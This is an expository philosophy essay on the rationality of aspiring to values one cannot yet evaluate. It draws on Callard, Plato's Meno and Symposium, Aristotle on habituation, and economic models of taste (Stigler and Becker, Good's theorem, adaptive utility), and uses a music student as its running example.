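# The rational pursuit of values one cannot yet evaluate

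## What it means to seek a value one does not yet have

People often set out to care about something before they can say what is good about it. They take up wine or philosophy, emigrate in the hope of making a foreign place home, or decide to have children. Such a person is trying to acquire a value she does not yet have, and she expects to understand the thing's worth as she goes. Philosophers disagree about whether she can do this rationally, because she can judge the project only by her present values, and she cannot use those to assess the value she is seeking. The question belongs to both ethics and the theory of rationality.

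A student in a music appreciation class wants to love classical music but does not love it yet. If someone asks what she expects to get out of the class, she cannot give an answer that satisfies even herself. She is a leading example in the philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018). *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) contrasts her with a classmate who wants only the grade and would happily skip the music if he could get the same mark another way. She wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any method of earning it that did not bring her closer to music. Still, she has to force herself through the symphonies with tricks that people who already love music do not need. She promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, and she daydreams about walking into a concert hall as a person who appreciates music. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard,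 2018), a chapter of the book, describes a would-be music lover pinching herself to stay awake.

The music student already knows something about the value she is seeking. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard emphasizes the student's ignorance at the expense of what she does grasp. As he describes the case, she is already interested. Perhaps a piece once moved or baffled her, or she noticed that people she respects get more out of listening than she does. Either would be an honest reason for signing up. He is right that she needs some acquaintance of this sort, because without it we couldn't explain why she chose music over, to use his example, snail racing. Callard herself writes of an "inkling" of a value. The student has a partial grasp, meaning the incomplete appreciation of a value that someone has before fully holding it. Much of the later disagreement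 is about how much a partial grasp contains.

### Valuing, and believing a thing valuable

To say what the music student lacks, one needs an account of what it is to value something. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, adopts one from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who finds four components in it. A person who values a thing

1. believes that it is good,
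2. is emotionally sensitive to it,
3. sees it as a source of reasons to act, and
4. takes these attitudes to be warranted.

Callard believes that opera is valuable, but she does not value it. She imagines her mother travelling at great expense to Bayreuth, the German town that hosts the Wagner festival. The trip makes sense because her mother values opera. If Callard made the same trip to hear the same singers, people who know her would find it baffling. She has the first component of valuing, the belief that opera is valuable, but little of the rest. Most people are in the same position with many things. They agree that public transport or early childhood education is valuable, but neither affects their feelings or plans.

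Feeling and action are not enough either. A man may check his former partner's posts every night, feel a pang each time, and despise himself for it. He wishes he did not care, so he lacks the fourth component, and it would be odd to say that he values what he is doing.

The music student only partly fits this measure. She believes that music is good, perhaps mostly because other people have told her so. Her feelings for it are faint and come and go. She sees some reason to attend a concert, but a weak one. Callard's would-be music lover, for example, arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she cannot back out and see a film instead. The fourth component is the strangest in her case, because she thinks her boredom is a mistake and would endorse feelings that she does not have.

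Acquiring a value therefore means acquiring a cluster of attitudes that support one another. Callard prefers to speak of values, where others speak of desires or beliefs, because such a cluster reflects who a person is. People can disown a stray craving much more easily than something they believe in, feel for, act on and approve of caring about, so a change in values goes deeper than a change in habits or tastes.

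### Changing oneself, and being changed

Callard borrows a test from the philosopher Joseph Raz to distinguish changes that are a person's own work from those that merely happen to her. A change is her own work if she makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons. Someone who trains herself into a new accent because she thinks it will make her sound sophisticated meets this test, as does someone who stops eating meat because he thinks eating it is wrong. The test excludes a woman who loses her accent without noticing after years abroad and a man who stops eating meat because he can no longer buy it. Other cases are unclear, such as cutting off one's hair in a burst of anger or starting to exercise under pressure from friends, because it is hard to tell whether the person is responding to a reason. The music student appears to be changing herself, since she enrols, does the homework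 and pinches herself.

People who change themselves may be doing either of two quite different things, and Callard takes an example of each from her own life.

On a visit to relatives in Hungary, she kept refusing the meat they had cooked. She came to think that she was failing as a guest, and she already valued hospitality, with all four components in place. So she gave up vegetarianism. Because she thought that a good guest enjoys what her hosts serve, she also tried to overcome her distaste for meat. This is self-cultivation, which means changing oneself to serve values one already has. Her conception of the good, meaning what she valued and how she ranked it, did not change. She could work out from it what she had to change in herself, and she knew in advance what the change was for.

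Her other example is the doctorate in classics that she began at Berkeley in her early twenties. She thinks that if anyone had asked what she hoped to gain, she would have said something vague about "a fulfilling life". She translated thousands of pages, composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and Demosthenes, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She came to see the value of classics while she worked. She began to feel grateful to the generations of scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and then responsible for keeping the texts alive for other readers. None of this followed from her older interests, which, if anything, she was ready to rearrange around classics. Callard uses "aspiration" to mean working to acquire a value that one so far grasps only in part, and calls the person who does this an aspirant. Aspirants do not always succeed. Callard describes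 her own career in classics as brief and doomed, and she left for philosophy.

Self-cultivators can be ignorant as well, but their ignorance is easier to manage. A patient may have no idea how to cure her disease, but she knows she wants a cure and can leave the rest to a doctor. Someone who wants an entertaining evening but has not decided between company and a quiet night can still finish her work in the afternoon. In both cases the person knows enough about her goal to act, and what she doesn't know does no harm. The music student cannot set her ignorance aside in this way. She is unsure what makes music worth the effort, and she cannot leave that question to an expert, because answering it for herself is the point of taking the class.

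A class list does not show which students are aspirants. A person who takes the same class to unwind after work, or to impress her in-laws, is cultivating herself, since she already values calm or their good opinion and can check at the end of term whether the class provided it. People usually have mixed motives. The music student, for example, also wants the grade.

### The entry the music student cannot fill in

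Economists and philosophers often model rational choice with expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the kind that consists in choosing well given the ends one has. The expected utility of an option is the value of each of its possible outcomes to the agent, multiplied by the probability of that outcome, and summed:

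$$EU = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + \dots + p_nu_n$$

According to the theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the music student is deciding how to get to campus and puts the chance of a dry morning at 0.8. Cycling is worth 10 to her in the dry and 0 in the rain, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The bus is worth 6 in any weather, so she should cycle.

Suppose she is choosing between the music class and a psychology class. She knows she enjoys psychology and scores that class at 6. She puts her chance of coming to love music at 0.4, perhaps after asking how earlier students fared. If she doesn't come to love it, she will have sat through a dull term with a few good moments, which she scores at 3. If coming to love music would be worth *u* to her, the music class has an expected value of 0.4*u* + 0.6 × 3, or 0.4*u* + 1.8, and it beats psychology if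 *u* is greater than 10.5.

She has no good way of telling whether it is. If she judges a life full of concerts by what she enjoys today, it looks poor because concerts bore her. To judge it as she would after a successful class, she would need preferences that she does not have. Callard makes the related point that what aspirants do is not usually the best way to satisfy the preferences they start with.

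A defender of the theory can reply that the student should just guess, as she did about the rain. For a decision as minor as taking one class, a rough guess may be all she needs. But when she guesses about the rain, she is unsure only of the weather and knows exactly how much she minds getting wet, whereas when she guesses at *u* she is unsure of her own values, which the class will change if it works. She could ask people who took the class and now love music. They will probably tell her that it was worth it, but they will be judging by the values they acquired there. This uncertainty about one's future values matters far more in a choice such as having a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul counts that as a transformative experience, one that teaches a person what she could not know without it and also changes her core preferences, the ones that shape most of her other choices and her sense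 of who she is.

### The dilemma

The difficulty also has a more general form that does not involve numbers. Whether or not the music student's present values justify taking the class, she does not seem to acquire a new value rationally. If they do justify it, a love of music seems to be something she already had reason to want, and it is hard to see what is new about it. If they do not, she seems to have no reason to take the class, and the change in her values looks like a whim or an accident.

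Callard develops a version of this from Galen Strawson's 1994 attack on the idea of moral responsibility. Someone values an end, E, and comes to value M because she sees that M is the means to E. She has only worked out a consequence of a value she already had. If she used to hate M, getting over that hatred looks like a real change. But her discovery that E requires M does not explain the change, because she could just as well have kept the hatred and given up E. Maybe she cared about E more than she hated M, or some further value decided the matter. In that case, her old values determined the outcome. If nothing decided it, she embraced M at random and cannot take credit for the result.

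If E was itself once new to her, we still have to explain how she came to value E, and then what led her to E, and so on back to a time when she was too young to have chosen anything.

Strawson asked whether people are responsible for what they become, which is more a question of authorship than of rationality. Raz's test connects the two, because it treats a change as someone's own work only when she responds to what she takes to be a reason. By that test, a student who can see no reason to take the class is neither rational in taking it nor the author of what follows. Callard sums up Strawson's challenge as two requirements. Some relation of justification must connect the earlier self with the later one, and the later self must have at least one value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. These requirements look impossible to satisfy together, at least if the later self's values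 can be justified only by the earlier self's.

One natural response is to deny that the aspirant's case is special. Callard liked something about classics before she went to Berkeley, and a sceptic can say that this liking explains the rest of her studies just as hospitality explains the meat. Callard answers that an aspirant's early appreciation supports her only as the spongy mud of a swamp would, whereas a self-cultivator stands on firm ground from the start. She admits that this is a metaphor and that the sceptic may ask what it means literally. Still, the dilemma seems weakest here, because it treats "present values" as all-or-nothing. The music student's partial grasp of music is less than valuing it but more than nothing. The main question is whether a partial grasp can justify pursuing a value. Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, holds that it can do so only with the help of a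 new kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. The agent knows that a proleptic reason is an imperfect version of the reason she expects to grasp later. Katsafanas thinks that ordinary kinds of reason are enough, since people often act for reasons without fully understanding their goals.

### Possible, rational, good

We can ask separately whether people can pursue new values, whether they can do so rationally, and whether they end up with anything worth having. Katsafanas does not doubt that people aim at new values, but he disagrees with Callard about what it takes to explain why doing so is rational. Strawson's argument raises a more basic problem, because if it works, nobody is the author of a new value, not even a music student who seems to be trying hard to acquire one.

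Whether the result is good does not depend on how the person reached it. A man whose friends drag him to concerts may come to love music without ever having had a reason to try. Someone else may spend years reading a difficult author on the advice of readers she has every reason to trust, and find nothing of value in the work. Her pursuit may well have been rational even so.

In her 2017 paper, Callard sets this issue aside by assuming that all the changes she discusses are for the better. Elsewhere, as Wolfson reports, she denies that anyone could aspire to become a mobster, because there is no value there to acquire. Wolfson objects that if values are whatever structures a person's world, then omertà, the mafia's code of silence, can be a value like any other. Scheffler's four components seem to support Wolfson. A mobster can believe in the code, feel shame when he breaks it, act on it,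 and think he is right to care about it. A recruit who so far sees only part of the code's appeal can work at acquiring all four.

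## Plato and Aristotle on learning to love what is good

The dilemma about new values has the same structure as a much older puzzle about learning in Plato's *Meno* (c. 385 BCE; trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Meno, a rich young visitor to Athens, asks Socrates whether people become virtuous through teaching, through practice or by nature. Socrates answers that he does not even know what virtue is. Meno is sure that he knows, but Socrates refutes all three of his definitions. Meno complains that talking to Socrates numbs him, like touching an electric ray. He then asks how anyone could look for virtue without knowing what it is.

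### Meno's paradox

Meno puts the difficulty as three questions. How will Socrates look for a thing when he has no idea what it is? Which of all the things he does not know will he set out to find? And if he happens to come across it, how will he know that this is what he was looking for? Socrates thinks the questions are a debater's trick, and restates them as an argument:

1. A person either knows a thing or does not know it.
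2. If he knows it, he has no need to inquire into it.
3. If he does not know it, he cannot inquire into it, because he does not know what he is inquiring about.
4. So nobody can usefully inquire into anything.

This version drops the question about recognition, which is perhaps the hardest of the three. Someone meeting a stranger at a harbour can ask for a description beforehand, but Meno can't begin with a good description of virtue, because that is what he is looking for.

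An earlier exchange in the dialogue helps turn this into a puzzle about seeking goods. Meno has defined virtue as desiring fine things and being able to get them. Socrates replies that the desire makes nobody better than anyone else, because everyone wants good things. He argues that some people who want a bad thing believe it is good, so they are seeking the good, and that nobody wants a bad thing knowing it will harm them, because harm makes people miserable and nobody wants to be miserable. According to a note in the translation published by MIT OpenCourseWare, this argument is weak because the Greek word *kakon* covers both what is wicked and what is bad for the person who has it, and a man may want something wicked that profits him. The puzzle about goods needs only the weaker claim that people pursue what seems good to them in some way.

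Suppose that is true. If music already seems good to a person in the way it does to people who love it, she does not need to learn to value it. If it does not, she has no motive to seek it out, and she may not recognize its value when she meets it. A music student who is bored by a great symphony cannot tell from her boredom that this is the good she came for. Callard describes Meno's paradox in *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (2018), an interview on Conversations with Tyler. The economist Tyler Cowen remarks that the same kind of problem comes up in her own work, and she agrees. She later says it looks as if we would already need to be interested in something new to have a reason to get interested in it.

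The two puzzles differ slightly. A person who doesn't know the way to the harbour can still want very much to know it, but the music student lacks some of the desire as well as the knowledge. An answer to Meno that explains only how people come to know things may therefore not be enough for her.

### Recollection and true opinion

Socrates answers Meno with a story in which the soul learned things in earlier lives, and what people call learning is recollection of what they have forgotten. He illustrates this by giving a geometry lesson to an uneducated slave boy. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that square is four times as large as the first. He tries three feet, which is also too long, and then admits that he doesn't know. After more questions from Socrates, he sees that the diagonal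 of the original square is the side he needs.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*, Socrates rejects the first step of the argument, that a person either knows a thing or is ignorant of it. Something forgotten that one can still recall lies in between, as does a true belief that follows from what one already thinks, like the boy's belief about the diagonal. Socrates won't vouch for the details of the story about past lives, but he will stand by the claim, as Callard paraphrases it in the Conversations with Tyler interview, that "we'll be better and braver if we inquire than if we don't". This gives Meno a practical reason to start looking that does not depend on the theory.

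Later in the dialogue Socrates describes another middle state, true opinion. He argues that a man who has never been to the town of Larisa, but has the right opinion about which road leads there, will guide travellers as well as a man who knows the way. Meno asks why anyone should then value knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless their owners tied them down. True opinions do a great deal of good while they stay in the mind, but they soon escape. They become knowledge, and stay, when a person works out why they are true. Socrates calls this working out recollection.

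This partly explains the music student. She got her opinion that music is worth loving mostly from others, and if that opinion is true, it can lead her to the right classroom as well as knowledge would. The comparison with the statues also explains why she needs her chocolate and her promises to friends. Her opinion is not tied to anything she has found in the music, so she tends to lose it in the middle of the slow movement.

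A man with a false opinion about the road to Larisa sets off as confidently as a man with a true one, and Socrates does not say how a traveller could tell beforehand whether his opinion is true. The slave learns a fact about geometry but does not come to love the subject, and he never had to decide to study it, since Meno called him over and Socrates asked the questions. If learning to value music were recollection, the student would in some sense have had the value all along, so she would have a reason to pursue it, but it would not be new. At the end of the dialogue, Socrates suggests that good statesmen such as Themistocles get their true opinions as a kind of gift from the gods, which is why they cannot pass them on, but this account offers little help to anyone who wants to acquire a value on purpose.

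### Love between ignorance and wisdom

In the *Symposium*, Plato places the love of wisdom between knowledge and ignorance. Socrates, taking his turn to praise love at a party, repeats what he says he learned from a woman named Diotima. She told him that no god loves wisdom, because the gods already have it, and that ignorant people do not love it either, because they are satisfied with themselves and do not notice what they lack. Lovers of wisdom must therefore be somewhere in between. So is Love himself, who wants beauty and wisdom because he has met them without fully possessing them. Wolfson sees the aspirant in this description of Love, and remarks that the English word "partial" suits him because he has part of what he wants and is also fond of it.

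This fits the music student better than true opinion does, because someone who loves something she only half understands already has a motive to pursue it. Diotima also describes how such a love can grow. A young man begins by loving one beautiful body. He notices that other bodies have much the same beauty, comes to love them all, and thinks less of his passion for the first. He learns to prize beauty of soul above beauty of body, which leads him to the beauty of activities and laws, and then of the sciences. At last he sees beauty itself, which never fades and which makes all the other things beautiful. Blondell's *Where is Socrates on the "Ladder of Love"?* treats this ascent as the climax of the dialogue's recurring images of travel. Like the man on the road to Larisa, the lover can head for a place he has never seen.

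The lover does not need to want beauty itself at the start. At each stage he looks for more of what he already loves and finds something larger than he expected. A boy infatuated with one person would hardly be pleased to hear that he will one day look down on the infatuation, and his present conception of the good gives him little reason to hope for that. So a sceptic who says that the lover wanted beauty all along, and merely found better ways to get it, seems wrong about the early stages. The sceptic could liken him to Callard, who served her old value of hospitality in Hungary by learning to eat meat.

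Diotima says the lover makes the climb only if he goes about it correctly or has someone lead him. Plenty of people presumably stay with the first body, or move on to a second and a third without learning anything. Plato allows the motive at the start to be a low one. Wolfson cites the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates compares the soul to a charioteer with two horses, one noble and one lustful. The lustful horse drags the lover towards the beloved, and without it he and the beloved would never begin their life of philosophy together. This is a believable account of how people start, but it is less clear that it makes starting rational. A person dragged along by lust is not yet responding to a reason, so by Raz's test the beginning would be something that happened to him, even if the rest was his own work.

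### Alcibiades

Just as Socrates finishes, the politician and general Alcibiades bursts in drunk and gives a speech praising Socrates instead of love. The party takes place in 416 BCE, when Alcibiades was probably at the peak of his political career, according to Beyond the Boundaries of Fantasia's *Speech of Alcibiades in Praise of Socrates*. The next year he became a leader of the Athenian expedition to Sicily, and he fled to Sparta when the Athenians prosecuted him for sacrilege.

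Alcibiades tells the guests that Socrates is the only man who has ever made him feel ashamed. When he listens to Socrates, he feels that his own life is no better than a slave's. He cannot refute Socrates' view that he ought to live differently, but as soon as he leaves, he goes back to his old ways and to the admiration of the crowd. He also describes the night he tried to seduce Socrates. He told Socrates that nothing mattered more to him than becoming the best man he could be, and that nobody could help him more, so it would be stupid to refuse Socrates anything. Socrates turned down the sex and proposed that from then on they think things through together and do whatever seemed best to them both, but Alcibiades still felt insulted.

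Alcibiades is Callard's first major example of an aspirant, though a failed one. On her reading, he partly grasps the value of philosophy, because he knows how his choices will look to him when he is next with Socrates, but he also keeps pursuing honour. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of her book, describes him as torn between a political career and Socratic wisdom. Callard thinks that he is irrational because he does not aspire enough, and that this is his own fault, since one person cannot make another virtuous. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, she imagines Socrates answering the charge of having corrupted him by saying that Alcibiades "didn't try hard enough" and walked away from an open door. His failure is useful to her theory because, if aspirants can be rational, there should also be irrational ones.

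Wolfson doubts that Alcibiades was pursuing philosophy at all, because Alcibiades describes pursuing Socrates. He tried to seduce Socrates as a shortcut, hoping to trade his body for everything Socrates knew, and he sulked when Socrates invited him to do philosophy. He is ashamed of his life but shows no liking for the life Socrates recommends. Callard concedes elsewhere that a person without some grasp of a value merely flails. Her example is Sydney Carton, the dissolute lawyer in *A Tale of Two Cities*, who cannot picture himself as a different man and so does not aspire to be one. Wolfson suggests that the same is true of Alcibiades. He adds that if a man's trouble is wanting two things he cannot have together, that is a familiar kind of irrationality and needs no new theory. The complaint is part of his broader objection that Callard leaves desire out of aspiration.

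Both of them can find some support in the speech. Alcibiades says that philosophy has bitten him in the soul like a snake, and he describes both Socrates' words and his company as overpowering. He knows what it is like to be affected by philosophy, which is a sort of partial grasp, and probably more than Wolfson allows him. But he does not do any philosophy, so "failed aspirant" fits what he says he wants much better than what he does. The music student pinches herself to stay awake at the symphony, whereas Alcibiades, by his own account, stops his ears and runs from Socrates as if from the Sirens.

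Other readers view Alcibiades more favorably. *Alcibiades ΠΟΛΥΤΡΟΠΟΣ* argues that Plato presents him as the character in the dialogue who comes closest to Socrates in philosophical attainment. *Speaking Truth to 'Platonism'?* (2025) reads his devotion to Socrates as an individual partly as a reply to the impersonal love that Diotima recommends. If that is right, his devotion may express doubt that the top of her ladder is worth reaching.

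### Becoming just by doing just acts

Wolfson compares Alcibiades to the weak-willed man in Aristotle, who can recite a proof without understanding it. Aristotle thought that argument alone would never cure such a person. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become lyre players by playing the lyre. He anticipates the objection that someone must already be just to do just acts, just as someone must already know grammar to write grammatically, so the learner has no way to begin.

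Aristotle replies that even in grammar a person can get a sentence right by luck, or because someone tells him what to write. Virtue asks for still more than a correct result. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, sets out what the beginner is working towards. He should come to

- know fully what he is doing,
- choose virtuous acts for their own sake, and
- act from a settled state of character.

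When a boy returns a borrowed toy because his father insists, he does a just act, but not in the way a just person would. He can therefore practise just acts before he is a just person.

Burnyeat argues that practice teaches the boy something. This could be doubted, because repetition might only make him return things without thinking, and because habituation, as Smith (1988) explains, works on an irrational part of the soul. Burnyeat's argument relies on a distinction Aristotle draws between "the that" and "the because". A person has "the that" when he knows that an act is noble or just, and "the because" when he also understands why.

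A child hears from his parents that sharing is just, and he believes them. They get him to share repeatedly, and in time he starts to enjoy it. He can now say that he has learned that sharing is just. Burnyeat thinks a child who had only been told so could not mean the same thing by these words, because this child has found out for himself what he first took on trust. He still cannot explain why sharing is just. He will be able to do so later, when he gains practical wisdom, the understanding that lets a person work out what to do in circumstances nobody prepared him for. Practical wisdom also corrects some of what he learned as a child. Burnyeat points out that Aristotle lists habituation beside perception and induction as a way of grasping starting points. People learn that fire is hot by perception, and they learn that certain acts are just by being brought up to act justly.

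Pleasure matters so much here because Aristotle treats it as the sign of a person's character. If one man turns down a second helping gladly and another does so resentfully, only the first is temperate. On Burnyeat's reading, learning to enjoy just acts for what they are is hardly different from learning that they are worth doing for what they are. Burnyeat says the same of skiing in a passage that Wolfson quotes. Anybody can tell a person that skiing is enjoyable, but in the fuller sense she learns it only by trying it and coming to enjoy it.

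Burnyeat's account of learning through enjoyment works better for skiing than for justice. Someone who enjoys skiing has learned most of what there is to know about whether it is enjoyable, but a child may enjoy sharing because it earns him praise. To learn to love justice, he has to enjoy sharing because it is just, and it is hard to see how he could unless justice already appealed to him. Burnyeat can answer that the appeal and the enjoyment develop together, which is plausible, but then the child doesn't learn to value justice through pleasure alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle: Ethics* describes a smaller role for habit, which is to remove whatever stops a person from seeing that an act is beautiful.

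*The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* argues, against some interpreters, that a learner can become virtuous without acting from virtuous motives at first. By doing virtuous acts, she can discover something about them that she would not learn from watching other people, and this discovery can change what motivates her. On this view, a man who joined a music class to impress his in-laws could come to love music, even though he did not start as an aspirant.

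Because so much depends on early habits, Aristotle discusses whether fathers or the community should educate the young. He wants laws to regulate their upbringing and to keep guiding them as adults. He says that people who live by their feelings do not listen to arguments, and that habit must first prepare a listener's soul, like soil that is to feed a seed. He also observes that people resent anyone who opposes their impulses, even when that person is right, but do not resent a law that requires the same thing.

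### Why an adult should begin

Aristotle's account fits the music student well once she is in the class. She has been told that music is good, she practises listening, and if things go well she will come to enjoy it and find out that what she was told is true. She will also be better able to explain why music is good, though perhaps never completely. Burnyeat's stages make it easier to see how her partial grasp of music's value can grow without a sudden leap from one set of values to another.

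A child, however, does not have to decide whether to begin, because his parents decide for him. Burnyeat notes that Aristotle's lectures are for people who already want to act well and need to understand better what to do and why. Aristotle answers anyone else by quoting the poet Hesiod, who ranks the man who knows things for himself first and the man who takes good advice second, and says the man who does neither is no good at all. An adult can start on somebody's advice, as the second man does, and this is often reasonable. But unlike a child, who does not choose his parents, she has to choose whose advice to take about something she cannot yet judge.

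Her later enjoyment will not prove that the advice was good either. On Aristotle's view, noble acts are pleasant by nature, so a person who learns to enjoy them is seeing them correctly. But a mafia recruit can learn to enjoy keeping the code of silence through the same kind of training, and his new enjoyment may feel just as much like a discovery.

Justice is also an easier case for Aristotle than music, because he thinks that nobody can live well without the virtues. That gives every adult a reason to acquire them, at least if she accepts his account of a good life. But people can live well without opera, so an adult who takes it up needs her own reason for choosing it over sailing or chess. At the start, she may have little more than other people's enthusiasm and a faint liking for a few of the tunes.

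## New tastes as investment or as information: formal models from 1967 to 2025

An economist might say that this adult does not need a new value. Perhaps she already wants what music offers but gets little of it because her ear is untrained. Or perhaps her tastes are settled and she doesn't yet know how much she would like music. In either case she could judge the class by her current preferences, and the dilemma about new values would not arise.

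### Listening as an investment

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the University of Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that someone who cannot yet evaluate what she pursues lacks skill. They propose that tastes hardly change and are much the same in everyone, so there is no more to dispute about them than about the Rocky Mountains. This is an unusual reading of their title, the old saying that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that tastes differ and nobody can be argued out of his own. In their view, when people start to behave differently, economists should look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices that no shop displays.

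Music looks like a counterexample. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that people do not ultimately want concerts or records. They want something they produce from these with their own time and skill, much as a cook produces a meal, and in this case the product is "music appreciation". A listener's utility is

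$$U = U(M, Z)$$

where *M* is the music appreciation she produces and enjoys, and *Z* is everything else she produces and enjoys. The function *U* stands for her tastes, and it stays the same all her life. In any period *j*, she produces appreciation according to

$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j)$$

where *t* is the time she spends on music and *S* is her stock of training and experience as a listener, which Stigler and Becker call music capital. More time yields more appreciation, more capital does too, and capital makes each hour more productive. She builds up capital by listening, with some help from her general education, *E*:

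$$S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

An example with two college terms shows how this works. The student's appreciation equals her hours multiplied by her capital. Her capital starts at 1, and every 10 units of appreciation in the autumn add 1 to it by the spring. An hour of films gives her 1.5 units of other enjoyment, and she values a unit of either kind equally. She has 20 free hours in the autumn and 10 in the spring.

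| | Autumn | Spring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films in both terms | 20 × 1.5 = 30 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | 45 |
| Music in both terms | 20 × 1 = 20 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 50 |

In the autumn she would enjoy film more than music. By the spring her capital has risen to 3, an hour of music gives her twice as much as an hour of film, and over the year she gets more from music than she would have from film. Her friends will say that she has come to love music, but Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes are the same and she has become a more efficient listener.

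They also describe the change as a fall in price. The "shadow price" of a unit of appreciation is what it really costs her to produce:

$$\pi_j = \frac{w}{MP_j} - A_j$$

Here *w* is the value of an hour of her time, *MP* is the extra appreciation she gets from one more hour, and *A* is the value of the time that a unit of appreciation now will save her later. In the autumn a unit takes her an hour but saves her about twenty minutes in the spring, so its full price is about forty minutes. In the spring the full price is twenty minutes, so she consumes more appreciation, 30 units instead of 20, in half as many hours. Stigler and Becker also use the model to explain why educated people listen to more "good" music, and why the old change their habits less than the young, who have more years left to benefit from a new skill.

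This account fits some people well. A woman who played the piano as a child and wants to take it up again knows what she wants from it and lacks only the skill. The account also explains why boredom need not discourage the music student, since the first hours are dull for everyone.

But the student in the example knew from the start how much a unit of music appreciation was worth to her compared with other enjoyment. If she had valued it half as much, her year of music would have been worth 25 and her year of films 45, so she should have kept watching films. A former pianist can judge this relative value from memory, but a beginner has experienced almost none of the appreciation she is supposed to be valuing.

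Stigler and Becker could reply that they are explaining behaviour, not advising students. They admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful its predictions are. An economist may well predict concert attendance by assigning people a utility function they could never have consulted. But a successful prediction would not show that the student had a reason to enrol, which was the original question.

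Stigler and Becker also quote the sociologist Herbert Blumer, who says tastes begin as vague inclinations and dissatisfactions and take definite form only when someone offers a model. This is close to what a partial grasp is like. They answer that people who follow fashions are seeking social distinction, which those people wanted all along. This explanation fits the man who takes the class to impress his in-laws much better than it fits the student. Near the end of the paper, they say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

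### Why free evidence is worth having

If the student's problem is that she doesn't know her own tastes, the class is a way to learn about them. In a three-page note in 1967, I. J. Good proved a general result in decision theory about when learning is worthwhile. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A woman betting on a horse called Eclipse knows that the champion jockey will ride it, along with many other things about the race. She ought to use everything she knows, but on the theory of probability that Ayer was criticizing, the probability based on the jockey alone is just as correct as the one based on all her evidence. Good showed that she can expect to do at least as well by using more of her evidence. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note he never published, and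 Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a short version of the proof. Someone has to choose one of several acts, *A*, and can first learn which of several answers, *E*, to some question is true. If she chooses now, she must pick a single act to cover every possible answer, and the best she can expect is

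$$EU(\text{now}) = \max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

If she learns the answer first, she can pick the best act for each one:

$$EU(\text{learn}) = \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

Learning first cannot have the lower expected utility, because she remains free to do what she would have done anyway. It has the higher one if there is some chance that the answer will change her choice. The proof relies on several assumptions:

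- The evidence costs her nothing, in effort as well as money.
- Neither looking at the evidence nor choosing an act affects how likely the relevant states of the world are.
- Afterwards, she will revise her probabilities by the standard Bayesian rule and choose whatever then has the highest expected utility.
- Learning the answer does not change what any of the acts is worth to her.

The last assumption is a problem here. Schwarz describes a reader who would rather read a crime novel than a biography. She could read a free plot summary first, but it would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so she is right to refuse. A good music class has the opposite effect. It helps a student discover how much she enjoys a symphony, but it also makes the symphony more enjoyable. That is hardly a reason to skip the class, but it means Good's theorem alone cannot show that she should go.

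### Finding out what one likes

As Herbert Simon observed, an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot built a theory around this kind of ignorance, which they called adaptive utility. They treat a person's own utility function as one more unknown quantity for her to estimate from experience. Suppose *θ* stands for her true tastes, which she doesn't know for certain. She values an option *x* at its average over all the tastes she might turn out to have:

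$$EU(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(x \mid \theta)$$

Each time she tries something, she compares how much she liked it with how much she expected to, and revises her probabilities for *θ*. This changes only her beliefs about her tastes.

If she had only one choice to make, the theory would give her no new advice, and she would just act on the average. The theory matters when she will choose again, because she may then do better by trying something that looks worse today. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, call such exploration a form of investment whose return is information, and say that people who explore more early on learn their utility function sooner.

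In the earlier example, the music student had to commit to a whole term. Suppose she can now attend a single trial class, which is worth −1 to her because of the time and tedium. Her usual pursuit, films, is worth 4. Music would be worth 10 if she came to love it and 0 if she did not, and she will know which after the trial. She puts her chance of loving it at 0.2.

If she had to choose at once, music would be worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2, and she should stick with films. If she goes to the trial, she can take up music if she loves it and return to films if she does not:

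$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 4 - 1 = 4.2$$

This is slightly more than 4, so she should go. If her chance of loving music is *p*, the class is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − 1, which equals 4 when *p* is one in six. If *p* is lower than that, she should skip the class.

This improves on simply comparing music with films. It shows how someone can rationally try something she will probably dislike, because she can stop if she does. People often explore food, sports and holiday places this way.

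However, a single class may not be enough to show whether she would come to love music. Suppose that only one in ten future music lovers enjoys the first class, and nobody else does. Her chance of enjoying it is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If she is bored, her chance of being a future music lover drops only from 0.2 to about 0.18, which is still too low to justify taking up music at once. The trial is now worth 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 4 − 1 = 3.12, less than the 4 she gets without it, so she should stay away. If her ear needs training, as Stigler and Becker suppose, then early boredom is mostly an unpleasant part of the training and only weak evidence about whether music is for her.

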